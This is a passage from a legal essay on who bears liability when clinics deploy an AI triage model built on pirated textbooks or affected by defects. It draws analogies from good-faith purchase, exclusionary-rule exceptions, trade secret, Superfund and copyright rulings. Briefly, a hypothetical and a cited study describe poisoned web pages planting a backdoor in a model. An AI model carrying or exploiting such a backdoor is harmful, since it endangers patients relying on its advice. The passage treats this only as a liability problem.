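This hurt consumers because a dealer could sell someone a useless car on credit and pass the contract to a bank, and the customer would still owe the bank every payment. In 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted the Holder Rule. It requires sellers to put a notice in consumer credit contracts saying that whoever holds the contract is subject to any claim the customer has against the seller. According to the FDIC's *FTC Rule* (2024), a chapter of a manual for US bank examiners, a bank that buys a contract with this notice can't claim to be a holder in due course. A bank that accepts a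 contract without the notice may count as a participant in the seller's violation.

Suppose a customer agrees to pay $9,000 for a car, has paid $2,000, and then learns that the dealer lied about damage that makes the car worthless. Before the rule, the customer could still have owed the bank $7,000. Now the customer can stop paying and recover up to $2,000 from the bank, because the notice caps recovery at the amount the customer has paid. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Preservation of Consumers' Claims and Defenses* (2019) kept the rule unchanged after a review and reported that no commenter wanted to abolish it. The rule doesn't cover credit cards or home mortgages.

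The bank in this example did nothing wrong, but it chooses which dealers to work with and can spot one that attracts complaints more easily than the customer can. The clinics are in a similar position, because they choose the supplier and a patient has no say in which model they use. But the cap would suit medical harm poorly, because a patient who used a free triage website would have paid nothing and so could recover nothing.

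The cap applies only to liability that the bank takes over from the seller. One consumer group told the FTC that, under the agency's staff guidelines, a bank is also liable for its own misconduct, without that limit. A similar distinction matters for deployers, who might be responsible for a developer's mistake, their own, or both.

### Why no rule gives everyone a reason to be careful

When the thief has vanished, a court has to choose between an owner and a buyer who may both be innocent. Schwartz and Scott, in *Rethinking the Laws of Good Faith Purchase*, argue that this is an economic problem with no perfect solution, because the owner and the buyer can't both bear the whole loss. An owner will guard her goods properly if she bears all of it, and a buyer will investigate the seller properly if he does.

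Suppose a painting is worth $10,000. The owner can spend $300 on an alarm that makes theft four percentage points less likely. A buyer can spend $300 on a check of the painting's history that makes buying a stolen one four percentage points less likely. Each precaution saves $400 on average for someone who bears the full $10,000 loss, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the law always favours the owner, but owners find their stolen paintings only half the time. Each precaution then saves the person paying for it only about $200, so neither the owner nor the buyer spends the $300.

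Schwartz and Scott would let owners recover their goods only if they had taken reasonable precautions. The owner in the example would install the alarm, because without it she could lose the right to recover the painting. Buyers would still investigate too little. The proposal would also apply to owners who handed over their goods because of a fraud, who currently can't recover them from a good-faith buyer.

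American courts have sometimes asked much less of owners. In the late 1960s the Guggenheim Museum found that a Chagall was missing but didn't tell the police or publicise the loss. A collector had bought the work in good faith from a New York gallery. New York's highest court held that the museum's lack of diligence did not bar its claim under the statute of limitations, although the collector could still argue that the delay had been unfair to her.

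Economists and lawyers disagree about whether protecting the buyer or the owner better deters theft. Merryman points out that protecting buyers gives owners a reason to guard their property better, but a thief can also charge more for a painting that the buyer can keep. These arguments rest more on theory than on measured theft rates, and legislators don't seem to have settled on an answer. *247 Jurisdictions in the World Get the Good-Faith Purchase Problem Wrong* (Chang, 2018) identifies at least 23 versions of the rule, including some that protect buyers who didn't act in good faith. *Good-Faith Purchase* (Chang, 2023), a later book chapter, counts 21.

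Chang thinks market overt, the rule that England abolished, comes closest to giving owners, dealers and consumers the right incentives. If the owner and a consumer have both been careful, Chang would give each of them half of the disputed object and hold an auction between them. In a simple version, an owner who values a painting at $12,000 would outbid a buyer who values it at $9,000, and would pay the buyer for the other half. The auction avoids one of the main objections to splitting the loss, that a court would have to decide what the painting is worth.

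Crawford (2025) argues in *The Riddle of the Good Faith Purchaser* that the law should aim mainly to discourage theft. For goods that can be registered, Crawford would let an owner win against a good-faith buyer only if the owner had registered them beforehand. Buyers could then easily check the register, and thieves would presumably find registered goods hard to sell.

A register for training data might list works whose owners don't allow AI companies to use them. Developers could check it before training, but it would not help the clinics much unless they also knew which works the developer had used. The training data summaries that EU law requires from developers might help, if they are detailed enough.

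Most of this debate also assumes that the wrongdoer has disappeared or can't pay. In version C, the developer may be a large company that is easy to find and able to pay. The publishers can sue it, and so can the clinics if they lose the model they paid for. Choosing between two innocent parties becomes difficult mainly when the developer is bankrupt, beyond the reach of the courts, or an anonymous person who uploaded the model's weights.

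### Buyers of infringing copies

Copyright law gives good-faith buyers much less protection than the law of goods. If a bookshop unknowingly buys 500 copies of a novel from a printer who had no right to make them, the shop risks a claim from the copyright owner if it resells them. Balganesh (2016), in *Copyright and Good Faith Purchasers*, considers this an anomaly and proposes that a good-faith buyer should get good title to infringing goods bought from the manufacturer before a court has ruled that the manufacturer infringed. The manufacturer's title would be voidable until that ruling, like Sitton's title to the Rolex, and void afterwards.

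This rule is attractive to deployers because a court judgment is public and has a date. The software firm in the clinic example can find out whether a court has ruled against the developer, even though it can't inspect billions of training documents. The rule would protect the firm if it bought a copy of the model in March and the judgment came in June.

The proposal would need some changes before it could cover AI models. It concerns objects that contain infringing content, and courts have disagreed about whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. Its main purpose is to let buyers resell things, while the clinics mostly want to keep using the model. A cut-off at judgment might also encourage a developer to sell as many copies as it could before the trial, or to settle so that no judgment ever came. The publishers could still claim compensation from the developer, but that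 claim is worth much less if the developer runs out of money.

### Whether a licence or hosted access is a purchase

Deployers who want to use the existing rule face a more basic problem, because they usually get a licence to use the model instead of buying it. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, decided a case surprisingly like the clinics' in *Rhone-Poulenc Agro, S.A. v. Dekalb Genetics Corporation* (2002). Rhône-Poulenc licensed a patented technology for herbicide-resistant corn to DeKalb, which passed the right to use it on to Monsanto. A jury later found that DeKalb had got its licence by fraud, and the trial court cancelled it. Monsanto argued that it should keep its own licence because it had paid for it and hadn't known about the fraud.

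The trial judge agreed with Monsanto, but the Federal Circuit didn't. It held that only someone who acquires title can be a good-faith purchaser, so the defence was not available to a company with a non-exclusive licence, which lets the owner license others too. The court quoted an official comment on a model law about software contracts: "There is no principle of bona fide purchaser of a mere contract right." According to the same comment, copyright and patent law don't protect good-faith buyers even when they receive a copy, which weakens the defence for a deployer that has downloaded a model's weights.

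The Department of Justice thought the decision was probably correct, but it doubted part of the reasoning. Because a patent statute protects some buyers, the court had inferred that Congress meant to leave out everyone else. The Department said this didn't necessarily follow. It also noted that the UCC protects people who lease goods in good faith, and that many of the reasons for protecting buyers apply to licensees. Monsanto, for example, was no better able than a buyer to detect fraud in someone else's negotiations.

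The brief also described a patent licence as essentially the owner's promise not to sue. On that view, a developer's licence can protect the clinics from the developer's claims, but the developer can't make that promise for a publisher.

Hosted access is even less like a purchase, and looks more like hiring a service. According to Tettenborn, English law gives hardly any protection to people who hire or use goods that belong to someone else, though it often protects buyers of the same goods. But clinics with hosted access need the defence less, because they hold no copy for a publisher to reclaim.

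A subscription also creates a timing problem. In 1870 the US Supreme Court said that a good-faith purchaser must have received title and paid in full. A clinic that pays every month never finishes paying. If it learns about the pirated textbooks in June, it might count as innocent for the first five months but not for the rest of the year.

### Whether free weights count as bought for value

A deployer that downloads a model for free may not get the protection a good-faith buyer gets. Under New York's version of the UCC, a "purchase" can include a gift, but only a purchaser who gives value can get good title from someone whose own title is voidable. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, a law firm's guide, quotes a ruling that a protected buyer of a patent "must be more than a donee". The usual reasoning is that someone who has to return a gift loses only a windfall, while a buyer loses the money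 they paid.

Courts have sometimes interpreted "value" broadly. In one famous American case, cancelling an old debt was enough. A deployer could argue that it gave value by promising to follow the conditions of the model's licence, though it would be a stretch to call that promise a price. The clinics might have a stronger argument than the software firm. If the firm downloaded the weights for free and charged the clinics for the finished assistant, the clinics at least gave value to the firm.

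The firm may also have spent a lot of money adapting the free model. The doctrine of accession sometimes protects people who improve another person's property in good faith. In *Wetherbee v. Green*, a Michigan case in the Open Casebook collection, a man cut timber that he believed he had permission to take and made it into barrel hoops. The standing timber was worth $25 and the hoops nearly $700. The court held that if he had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and owe the landowners only damages for the timber.

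In version C, the developer did most of the work of turning textbooks into a model, but it can't claim the good faith that accession requires if it knew the copies were pirated. The software firm acted in good faith, but its fine-tuning may have added very little compared with the original training. The *Wetherbee* court put great weight on how much value each side contributed, so the firm's argument would be stronger if its improvements were worth more than the model it started with.

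### Whether a lawsuit gives notice

Suppose a group of publishers sues the developer in January, the newspapers report it, and the clinics sign their contract in March. When they sign, the clinics have actual notice that the publishers claim the developer broke the law, but they don't know whether the claim is right.

The result may depend on how each rule describes notice. The Federal Circuit's general definition covers buyers who have no notice of any other claim to the property, and a buyer who has read about a lawsuit would have trouble meeting it. The entrustment rule protects a "buyer in ordinary course of business", which the West Virginia Legislature defines as someone who buys in good faith without knowing that the sale violates another person's rights. The clinics probably met this definition in March, since no court had decided anything. Balganesh's proposal also sets its cut-off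 at the judgment, not the start of the lawsuit.

If every lawsuit counted as notice, anyone could make a model risky to buy by suing its developer. If publishers had sued all the large developers, a careful clinic would have no safe model to choose. But if only a final judgment counted, a deployer could ignore strong evidence while the case went on, which can take years. A sensible court might look at what the lawsuit revealed. The clinics wouldn't learn much from a vague complaint, but internal emails in which the developer's staff discussed downloading pirated books would be difficult to ignore.

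### The rule settles who owns a thing, not who pays for an injury

These rules all deal with claims to a thing. Suppose an honest buyer pays a fair price for a car that the seller got with a bad cheque. The buyer has good title, so the previous owner can't take the car back. A mechanic then warns the buyer that the brakes are failing, but the buyer drives the car anyway and hits a cyclist.

Good title is no defence to the cyclist's claim, because the claim is about how the buyer drove. It would be the same if the buyer had got the car from an honest dealer. The cyclist never had a right to the car that the sale could have cut off. Likewise, a person who knowingly buys a stolen car has no right to keep it, but isn't automatically at fault if someone else crashes into it.

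The injured patient in version A is like the cyclist. Even if the clinics had bought the model outright, for a high price and without any suspicion, this would only mean that nobody else could take it from them. The defence doesn't help them in version B either, because the stranger who planted the poisoned web pages doesn't own the model and no previous owner is asking for it back.

Good-faith purchase therefore matters mainly in version C, and even there it doesn't settle every complaint. The patients whose forum posts the developer scraped may still object on privacy grounds, whoever owns the model.

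Some of the ideas also apply to injuries, especially that people should be responsible for what they knew or ought to have found out. But ownership depends on whether the clinics knew about somebody else's claim when they bought the model, while liability for an injury depends on whether they knew, or should have known, that it was dangerous by the time they used it on the patient. If the clinics bought the assistant in March and the developer warned them in June that it gave bad advice about asthma, their good faith in March would not be a defense against a claim by a patient hurt in July.

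## When an earlier wrong follows the goods

Good-faith purchase rules protect some honest buyers from the consequences of an earlier wrong. Under other rules, the wrong still counts against a thing after it changes hands, or against something made from it. Lawyers call such a thing tainted. If a court treated the clinics' model as tainted because the developer trained it on pirated textbooks (version C), the clinics might have to stop using it or pay the publishers, even though they did nothing wrong.

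The best-known American rule about taint comes from criminal procedure, and some writers want courts to apply it to AI models.

### The fruit of the poisonous tree

Suppose police search a house illegally and find a diary that reveals where its owner has hidden stolen jewels. The exclusionary rule generally stops prosecutors from using the diary at trial, or the jewels if the police found them only by reading the diary. Lawyers call the jewels the "fruit of the poisonous tree". The rule is mainly meant to deter illegal searches by police.

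The rule can let guilty people go free, so judges have made exceptions to it. One exception lets prosecutors use evidence that the police also got from an independent, lawful source. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse, saw bales wrapped in burlap and left without touching them. They then got a warrant without telling the judge about the break-in, came back about eight hours after the first entry and seized 270 bales of marijuana. The Court said that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the agents would have asked for the warrant even without the break-in, and sent the case back so that a lower court could find out. It reasoned that the police should be in the same position as if they had obeyed the law, not a worse one.

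The inevitable discovery exception covers evidence that police obtained unlawfully but would have found lawfully anyway. *Nix v. Williams* (1984) concerned the murder of a ten-year-old girl in Iowa. Police had promised the suspect's lawyer not to question the suspect during a long drive, but a detective got him talking and he led them to her body. Two hundred volunteers had been searching for her, and one team had come within two and a half miles of it. The Court allowed the evidence because the volunteers would have found the body anyway, probably within about five hours. The prosecution did not have to show that the detective had acted in good faith.

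Evidence may also be admissible if its connection to the illegal act is weak enough, which lawyers call attenuation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man who had just left a suspected drug house, without enough reason to suspect him of anything. The officer then learned of a warrant for the man's arrest over a traffic offence, arrested him and found methamphetamine in his pockets. The Court considered how much time had passed, whether anything had intervened, and how serious the officer's misconduct was. Only minutes had passed, which favoured the defendant, but the warrant was valid and unrelated to the stop, and the Court thought the officer had been careless at worst. It allowed the evidence. Justice Sotomayor objected that police could now stop people for no good reason and hope to find a warrant.

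The good-faith exception is the closest to the clinics' situation. In *United States v. Leon*, another 1984 decision (available on FindLaw), officers in California searched several homes under a warrant that a judge had issued on too little evidence, and they found large quantities of drugs. The Court ruled that prosecutors could use the drugs as evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the judge, and punishing them for the judge's mistake would do little to deter police misconduct.

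This exception could well decide *United States v. Chatrie*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search when they used Google's location data to identify people near a credit union during a robbery, but the majority didn't decide whether prosecutors could use the data. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply, so the defendant will probably gain nothing from the ruling.

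Each exception has a rough counterpart in version C. Much of the asthma information in the pirated textbooks probably also appears in books the developer licensed. The software firm's fine-tuning might weaken the connection between the piracy and the finished assistant. The clinics might have relied on the developer's word, as the officers in *Leon* relied on the judge. The developer might even argue that it would otherwise have bought the textbooks. This is hard to believe of a company that chose piracy to avoid paying, and it would also be a poor reason to leave the publishers unpaid.

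### Why the comparison with police searches is imperfect

The exclusionary rule restrains the state, and the taint does not really follow the evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals wrongfully searched a man's desk and gave incriminating papers to the government. No official had taken part in the search or known about it. The Court let the government keep the papers and use them to prosecute their owner. The result would have been different if the police had done the same search, even though the papers would have been just as stolen. In version C a private company copied the textbooks, so the rule itself would not apply.

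The exclusionary rule also doesn't make later holders pay. A prosecutor who can't use the jewels loses a piece of evidence but doesn't owe the diary's owner any money. People can sue the police for an illegal search, but that is a separate claim. A publisher in version C would probably want payment or an order to stop using the model, and the rule provides neither.

Excluding evidence also penalises the government, which employed the officers who broke the law, though the public bears some of the burden if a guilty person goes free. Taking a model away from the clinics would put much of the burden on organisations that had no part in the piracy. This might still deter developers, because customers would be reluctant to buy a model they could lose. But the deterrent would be weak if customers couldn't tell which developers had used pirated books.

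### How intellectual property law treats tainted products

Intellectual property law gives a closer comparison, because its rules apply between private companies and often involve money. In *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law*, Lemley (2017) looks at products that don't infringe anyone's rights but whose makers infringed someone's rights while developing them. For example, a company might use a patented microscope without permission and discover a new drug. The drug doesn't infringe the microscope patent, but the company might not have found it without a microscope.

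Trade secret law goes furthest in holding the maker of such a product liable. Lemley describes a case in which a company learned another firm's secrets while negotiating to buy it, then entered the market with its own product. The company had used the secrets partly to make its design different and avoid the other firm's patents, but the court still held it liable. A company can even be liable for using a rival's stolen records of failed experiments, although its product contains none of the things that failed.

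Courts can also take away the time that a thief gained, using a head-start injunction. Suppose a company needs two years to turn a secret into a product, and the secret becomes public when the product goes on sale. A rival who steals the secret after the first year could launch a year earlier than if it had waited for the secret to become public. A court can ban the rival from selling its product for a year, even if the secret has become public by then.

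Patent law is more lenient. Courts encourage companies to study a patented product and design a different one that avoids the patent. The difficult cases involve research tools, such as the microscope. Some patent owners have asked for "reach-through" royalties, which depend on the value of the final product instead of the research. Lemley says it is unclear whether the law allows them.

A jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion because DuPont had used Monsanto's patented soybean technology in research, even though DuPont had not yet sold anything. The companies later settled. Freilich (2022), in *Paths to Downstream Innovation*, notes that DuPont would not have infringed the patent if it had done the same research abroad. If liability for AI also depended on where a model was trained, developers would have a reason to train their models in whichever country had the weakest law.

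Copyright law generally doesn't cover a final product that contains none of the copied work. A mapmaker may use a competitor's map to check its own, and a software company may often copy a program to study how it works. But the copyright owner has much more power if some of the copied material is still in the product. A court once stopped the release of the film *12 Monkeys* because one scene showed a chair that copied the claimant's design.

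Honesty is not much of a defence in copyright either. Lemley cites a company that paid the wrong person for permission to print a list on T-shirts. It had acted in good faith but was still liable to the real author. In version C, a lot therefore depends on whether the model contains copies of the textbooks or has only learned from them. If it contains copies, even honest companies that download and copy the model may be at risk of liability. If it doesn't, the publishers may have a claim against the developer for copying the books during training, but a much weaker claim to control the model.

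### Lemley's three factors

Lemley doesn't think all these differences reflect a considered policy. He would decide how far an owner's rights should reach by looking at the infringer's mental state, how easily the owner can enforce its rights directly, and how much the infringer contributed to the final product.

Mental state matters because a penalty can deter only people who know they are taking a risk. Someone who knowingly infringes could have negotiated a licence instead, and a tougher remedy gives them a reason to do so. People who infringe by accident had no such choice, and a tougher remedy might only make them avoid lawful business that looks risky.

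Ease of enforcement matters mainly because some wrongs are hard to detect. Suppose a developer can save $10 million in licence fees by pirating books and has a one in four chance of getting caught. If it owes only the $10 million when caught, piracy costs it $2.5 million on average. It would have to owe $40 million before piracy stopped being profitable. Lemley accepts this argument for tougher remedies, but he is wary of a similar argument that owners should get more money just because the direct infringement earned very little. There is no obvious right amount for an owner to earn, and a low figure may mean that the infringer created most of the value.

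The infringer's contribution matters because a ban also takes away whatever the infringer added. Freilich describes how the company Idenix discovered and patented the use of a group of compounds to treat hepatitis C. Another company, Pharmasset, learned of the discovery and developed its own compound from that group, sofosbuvir, which became the first cure. A court said that humanity might have had no cure without both companies' work. This wasn't a case of taint, because Idenix claimed that the drug itself infringed its patent. Courts later held the patent invalid, but the case still shows how much a ban on a final product could harm people outside the dispute.

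In version C, the developer knowingly pirated the textbooks, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this. Both facts favour a tough remedy. But the developer also turned the textbooks into something very different and possibly valuable, which favours a mild one. Lemley thinks that when an infringer has contributed a lot, the owner should be paid for its own share of the value but shouldn't control the whole product. This suggests that the developer should pay the publishers, but that the model shouldn't be banned.

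The case for a tough remedy is weaker against the clinics. They didn't know about the piracy, and the publishers can sue the developer directly once they discover it. Lemley was writing about infringers, not their customers, so this extends his argument. The answer would also have to change if the developer were bankrupt or impossible to find.

### Innocent people who acquire trade secrets

Trade secret law holds thieves liable but gives some protection to people who innocently receive a stolen secret. Almost every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under the Act, a person who gets or uses a secret that someone else stole is normally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, about the theft. Lemley describes this rule as requiring at least negligence.

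Suppose the AI company trained its model with secret methods it stole from a rival. The software firm licensed the model in March without knowing about the theft. By June, it had spent $2 million building the triage assistant, and the rival wrote to it with convincing evidence of the theft. The firm would not be liable for anything it did before the letter, but it could be liable for using the secret methods afterwards, because it then knew they were stolen.

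The Act also takes account of what the firm had already spent. If the firm substantially changed its position before it had notice, and stopping it would therefore be unfair, a court can let it keep using the secret in return for a reasonable royalty. Under many title rules, by contrast, either the owner or the buyer gets the whole thing. The clinics might get less protection than the software firm, because making them stop would be less unfair if they pay month by month and could easily switch to another assistant.

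The clinics might not need this protection, because they may not be using the secret. Lemley cites California decisions holding that a customer doesn't misappropriate secret source code, the form of a program that programmers write, just by running the finished program. One of the courts compared the customer to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe. Clinics that send questions to a hosted model seem to be in much the same position. A software firm that downloads the weights and studies them might learn part of the secret, so its position is less clear.

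A later buyer that does use a stolen secret can be separately liable. In another case Lemley cites, one company misappropriated Hallmark's secrets and sold them to a second company, which used them. Hallmark could recover from both because the second company's use caused a separate injury.

### Hot goods and written assurances

The US Fair Labor Standards Act bans shipping or selling goods across state lines if the workers who made them did not get the minimum wage or overtime pay the Act requires. The ban on these "hot goods" can apply to a shop that had nothing to do with the workers' pay, because Congress wanted to stop goods made with underpaid labour from undercutting other goods.

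An exception to the ban lets a buyer resell the goods if it paid for them, acted in good faith, had no notice of a violation, and relied on the producer's written assurance that the goods "were produced" in compliance with the Act. A shirt retailer therefore has to get the assurance and can't ignore evidence that the assurance is false, but it doesn't have to audit the factory's payroll.

In 1987 the Supreme Court applied the ban to a lender that had seized a clothing maker's stock when the business failed. The workers had not received their last few weeks' pay. Being a creditor did not exempt the lender, but it could make the goods lawful to sell by paying the missing wages. A similar rule for AI might let a deployer clear a model by paying for licences to the pirated textbooks, if anyone could identify the books and work out what the licences should cost.

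A ban on shipping can also give officials a lot of power over people who haven't yet had a hearing. In 2012 the Department of Labor threatened to use the rule against blueberry growers in Oregon. The growers settled because their fruit might have spoiled while they argued the case, but a federal court later set the settlements aside for economic duress. A clinic that depended on its triage assistant every day might feel similar pressure to settle a publisher's claim, even a weak one.

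A written assurance suits training data fairly well, because the developer knows much more than the clinics about where the data came from. But dishonest developers could sign as easily as honest ones, so the assurance would mean more if the developer had to pay when it was false. The phrase "were produced" is also a problem for hosted models, because the developer may replace the model after giving the assurance. The clinics would presumably need a new assurance for each version, and someone would have to check that it had arrived.

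### Contaminated land

Under the US law on contaminated land, usually called CERCLA or Superfund, the current owner of a polluted site can be liable for cleaning it up, even if somebody else caused all the pollution decades before the owner bought it. Someone who paid $1 million for a site could face a clean-up bill of $5 million.

This discouraged companies from buying and reusing old industrial land. In 2002 Congress created a "bona fide prospective purchaser" defence. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that it protects buyers from liability that comes only from owning the land. Without the defence, redevelopment would be far riskier and lenders would be reluctant to finance it.

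A buyer can use this defence even with full knowledge of the contamination, unlike a good-faith purchaser of a watch. The buyer must meet eight conditions. The first, according to Wyche's *Brownfield Buyer Beware*, is that all disposal of hazardous substances happened before the purchase. The buyer must also have made "all appropriate inquiry" into the site's earlier owners and uses, must give any legally required notices, and must take appropriate care of the contamination. Under federal regulations, the inquiry includes interviews, a records search and a site visit.

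If the government has cleaned up a protected buyer's site and not recovered its costs, it can claim some of the money from the land, up to the amount the clean-up added to the land's value. In version C, the same idea would let innocent clinics keep their model but make them give up any savings they made because the developer didn't pay for its books.

*PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II* shows how a buyer can lose the defence. According to RT Specialty's *Developer liable to clean up pre-existing contamination*, companies made fertiliser on a 43-acre site in Charleston, South Carolina, from 1884 to 1972, and left arsenic and lead in the soil. In 2003 a property developer, Ashley, bought about 28 acres of it for a mixed-use project. Ashley sued PCS Nitrogen, the successor to an earlier owner, to recover money it had spent on the clean-up. PCS then claimed Ashley was liable too.

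Ashley had investigated the site before buying it. Elliott (2013), in *CERCLA Liability*, explains that Ashley still lost the defence because it did not clean out and fill old sumps, which are pits that collect liquid, when the structures above them came down. In April 2013 a federal appeals court held that Ashley had not taken appropriate care. Jones Day's *PCS Nitrogen secures first-impression ruling in CERCLA appeal* (2013), a notice from the law firm that represented PCS, says this was the first time a federal appeals court had considered the 2002 defence.

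Ashley had argued for a more lenient standard. It warned, according to Taft's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchaser Defense Rejected By Fourth Circuit*, that companies would not volunteer to redevelop polluted land if they might become liable for it. The court instead required care that was, in Jones Day's words, "at least as stringent" as the law already demanded of other innocent owners. The buyer must also prove that it met all eight conditions, so failing any one of them defeats the defence. Ashley's final share of the costs was only 5%, however, because the trial court divided the bill among several companies and the appeals court upheld the division.

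According to an article on JD Supra, a developer was liable because it couldn't prove that the soil it had moved while levelling part of the site was clean. The software firm could face a similar problem if it fine-tuned a defective model and a patient later claimed that the fine-tuning had made the defect worse. A record of tests from before and after the fine-tuning would help the firm answer that claim.

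The land rules also cover what a buyer does after the purchase, so they suit injuries better than the good-faith purchase rules. Under the land rules, the clinics in version A would have to ask sensible questions before buying the assistant and act on any later warning. Careful questions alone would not protect them, just as Ashley's investigation did not protect Ashley.

The difficulty is deciding what a deployer should ask. A laboratory can test soil for arsenic, but a clinic can't test a hosted model for every possible backdoor, and there is no agreed equivalent of the site visit and records search. If lawmakers left "appropriate inquiry" undefined, courts would have to define it after someone was hurt, and they might be tempted to require whichever test would have caught that defect.

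### Mixing clean and tainted data

Most training sets would contain both lawful and unlawful material, so a rule about taint has to cover mixtures. People have long faced this problem with money, and more recently with stolen cryptocurrency. Suppose a pool of 100 identical units includes 10 stolen ones, and its manager pays out 40. Because the units are identical, the number of stolen ones in the payment depends on the method of counting.

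If any stolen unit taints the whole pool, all 40 units in the payment are tainted, and so are the 60 left behind. If taint is proportional, each unit is 10% tainted and the payment contains 40 × 10/100 = 4 stolen units. If units leave the pool in the order they entered, and the stolen ones went in first, the payment contains all 10 stolen units and 30 clean ones. English courts have used this last method for some bank accounts since *Clayton's Case* in 1816. Its result depends entirely on the order in which units entered, since the payment would contain no stolen units if they had gone in last.

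Courts can also consider who did the mixing. In an 1880 English case, a solicitor put a client's money into his own bank account and then made withdrawals. The court presumed he had spent his own money first, so the client could still claim what was left. If the manager of the pool owned the other 90 units, this rule would treat the whole payment as clean and leave all 10 stolen units in the pool for their owner.

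**If any taint spoils everything,** one pirated textbook would taint the whole model, including its answers about subjects the book never mentions. This rule would be simple to apply and would give developers a strong reason to avoid using even one pirated book. But it would give a developer that had already used one no reason to avoid using a thousand more, and customers could lose a model even if 99.99% of its training data was lawful.

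Lemley criticises a somewhat similar US rule on design patents. It let Apple claim Samsung's entire profit on its phones because Samsung had copied parts of the iPhone's design, although people buy phones for many other reasons. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 2016 and sent the case back, suggesting that the award might have to be based on the profit from only part of the phone.

If taint is proportional, a model whose training set was 10% pirated would be 10% tainted. If the clinics had saved $40,000 by using it, they might owe the publishers $4,000. That seems fairer, but someone would have to decide what to count. Ten pirated textbooks among a hundred books would be 10% of the titles, but they might contain 30% of the words and supply an even larger part of the model's information about medicine.

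Proportional taint would work badly for an injury. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of one model's training text and still created a backdoor. If a similar backdoor caused a patient in version B to lose a foot, it would make no sense to attribute only 0.00016% of the injury to the poison, because those few documents could have caused all of it.

**If the first data in is the first out,** the result would depend on when the developer used the pirated textbooks, but this rule fits training poorly. A payment removes units from a pool, but an answer doesn't use up a textbook, and the same book can affect the first answer and the millionth. Developers also usually shuffle their training data. The order matters only between versions of a model. A version finished in January can't have learned from books pirated in February, so clinics that still use it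 should be safe, though they would need a reliable record of the model's lineage to prove it.

A court could avoid counting by asking what the model would have been like without the pirated books, which is similar to the question in *Murray*. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without them, but this could cost millions of dollars. The answer might also be misleading. If the developer had pirated 1,000 medical textbooks, leaving out any one of them might change almost nothing, because the other 999 cover the same facts. Each publisher would then seem to have contributed almost nothing, even if a model trained with none of the books would be useless for triage.

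## Models trained on unlawful copies or personal data

The share of pirated textbooks in a training set matters only if the publishers' claim covers the model itself, which depends largely on whether the weights contain copies of the books. In rulings one week apart in November 2025, courts in London and Munich disagreed on whether a model's weights contain copies of works it was trained on.

### Whether the works are still in the model

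Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into images. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that Getty withdrew its claim about copying during training before the trial ended, partly because it had trouble proving that the training took place in the UK.

Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies. Getty argued that the finished model was such a copy and that Stability had imported it. The judge accepted that the law can cover intangible things such as software. But she found that Stable Diffusion had never stored any of Getty's photographs, and described its weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" it had learnt.

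Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK, according to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge held that this wasn't enough, because an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point, even if only briefly. Her ruling may be overturned, since she gave Getty permission to appeal (Mondaq, *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*) and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

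In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in answer to simple prompts. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this made the weights a reproduction of them, even though the words exist there only as numbers. German law lets people copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception doesn't cover memorised text. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced. OpenAI could appeal.

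The two courts had different evidence as well as different statutes. A model can memorise a song that appears on thousands of web pages but keep nothing recognisable from a photograph that appeared once in its training data. In version C, the model might contain a famous passage of first-aid advice but no recoverable text from a specialist book on asthma, so each publisher would have to prove memorisation for its own books. One publisher's success could still be enough to stop the clinics from using the model, because nobody can easily remove a single passage from the weights.

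### Companies that use another firm's model

DeviantArt, an online art community, built an image generator called DreamUp on Stable Diffusion. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued DeviantArt in California, along with Stability AI and two other companies. DeviantArt pointed out that it had not trained the model, and that the artists could bring the same claim against anyone who used Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 the judge let the copyright claims continue against all four companies because the artists had plausibly alleged that the model contains compressed copies of their work.

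At that stage a judge assumes that the claimants' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not find that DeviantArt had infringed anything. But the case shows that a company can face years of litigation over a model it did not train. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a second case against DeviantArt, in which an automotive photography company complains about the use of at least 100,000 of its pictures.

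If the artists prove that the weights contain their work, even an innocent company could be liable in America just for copying the weights onto a server. Innocence mostly affects the damages. An owner who claims statutory damages is normally entitled to at least $750 for each work, but a court can reduce that to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. The reduced minimum for 1,000 textbooks would still be $200,000.

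English law is more lenient toward innocent companies. Pinsent Masons explains that a business that imports or possesses an infringing copy is liable for secondary infringement only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy infringes. The software firm in the clinic example could therefore hold the weights without this liability until it learned of the problem. But a judgment against the developer would probably give it reason to believe the weights infringe, and because possession continues, it would lose its protection from then on. By contrast, someone who buys a watch in good faith doesn't lose it on discovering the truth a year later. In Germany a copyright owner can get an injunction even against an innocent infringer, although damages require fault.

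The clinics are in a better position if they use a hosted model, because they hold no weights and a claim about copying or possessing the model would be weak against them. The assistant's output is a greater risk. If it reproduces a page of a textbook on the clinics' website, the publisher can bring a claim over that page however a court rules on the weights.

According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be liable when its Gemini model's answers infringe copyright. Google both trains Gemini and offers it to the public, so the case doesn't show how a court would divide responsibility between a company that trains a model and another that deploys it.

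### Training and the pirated library

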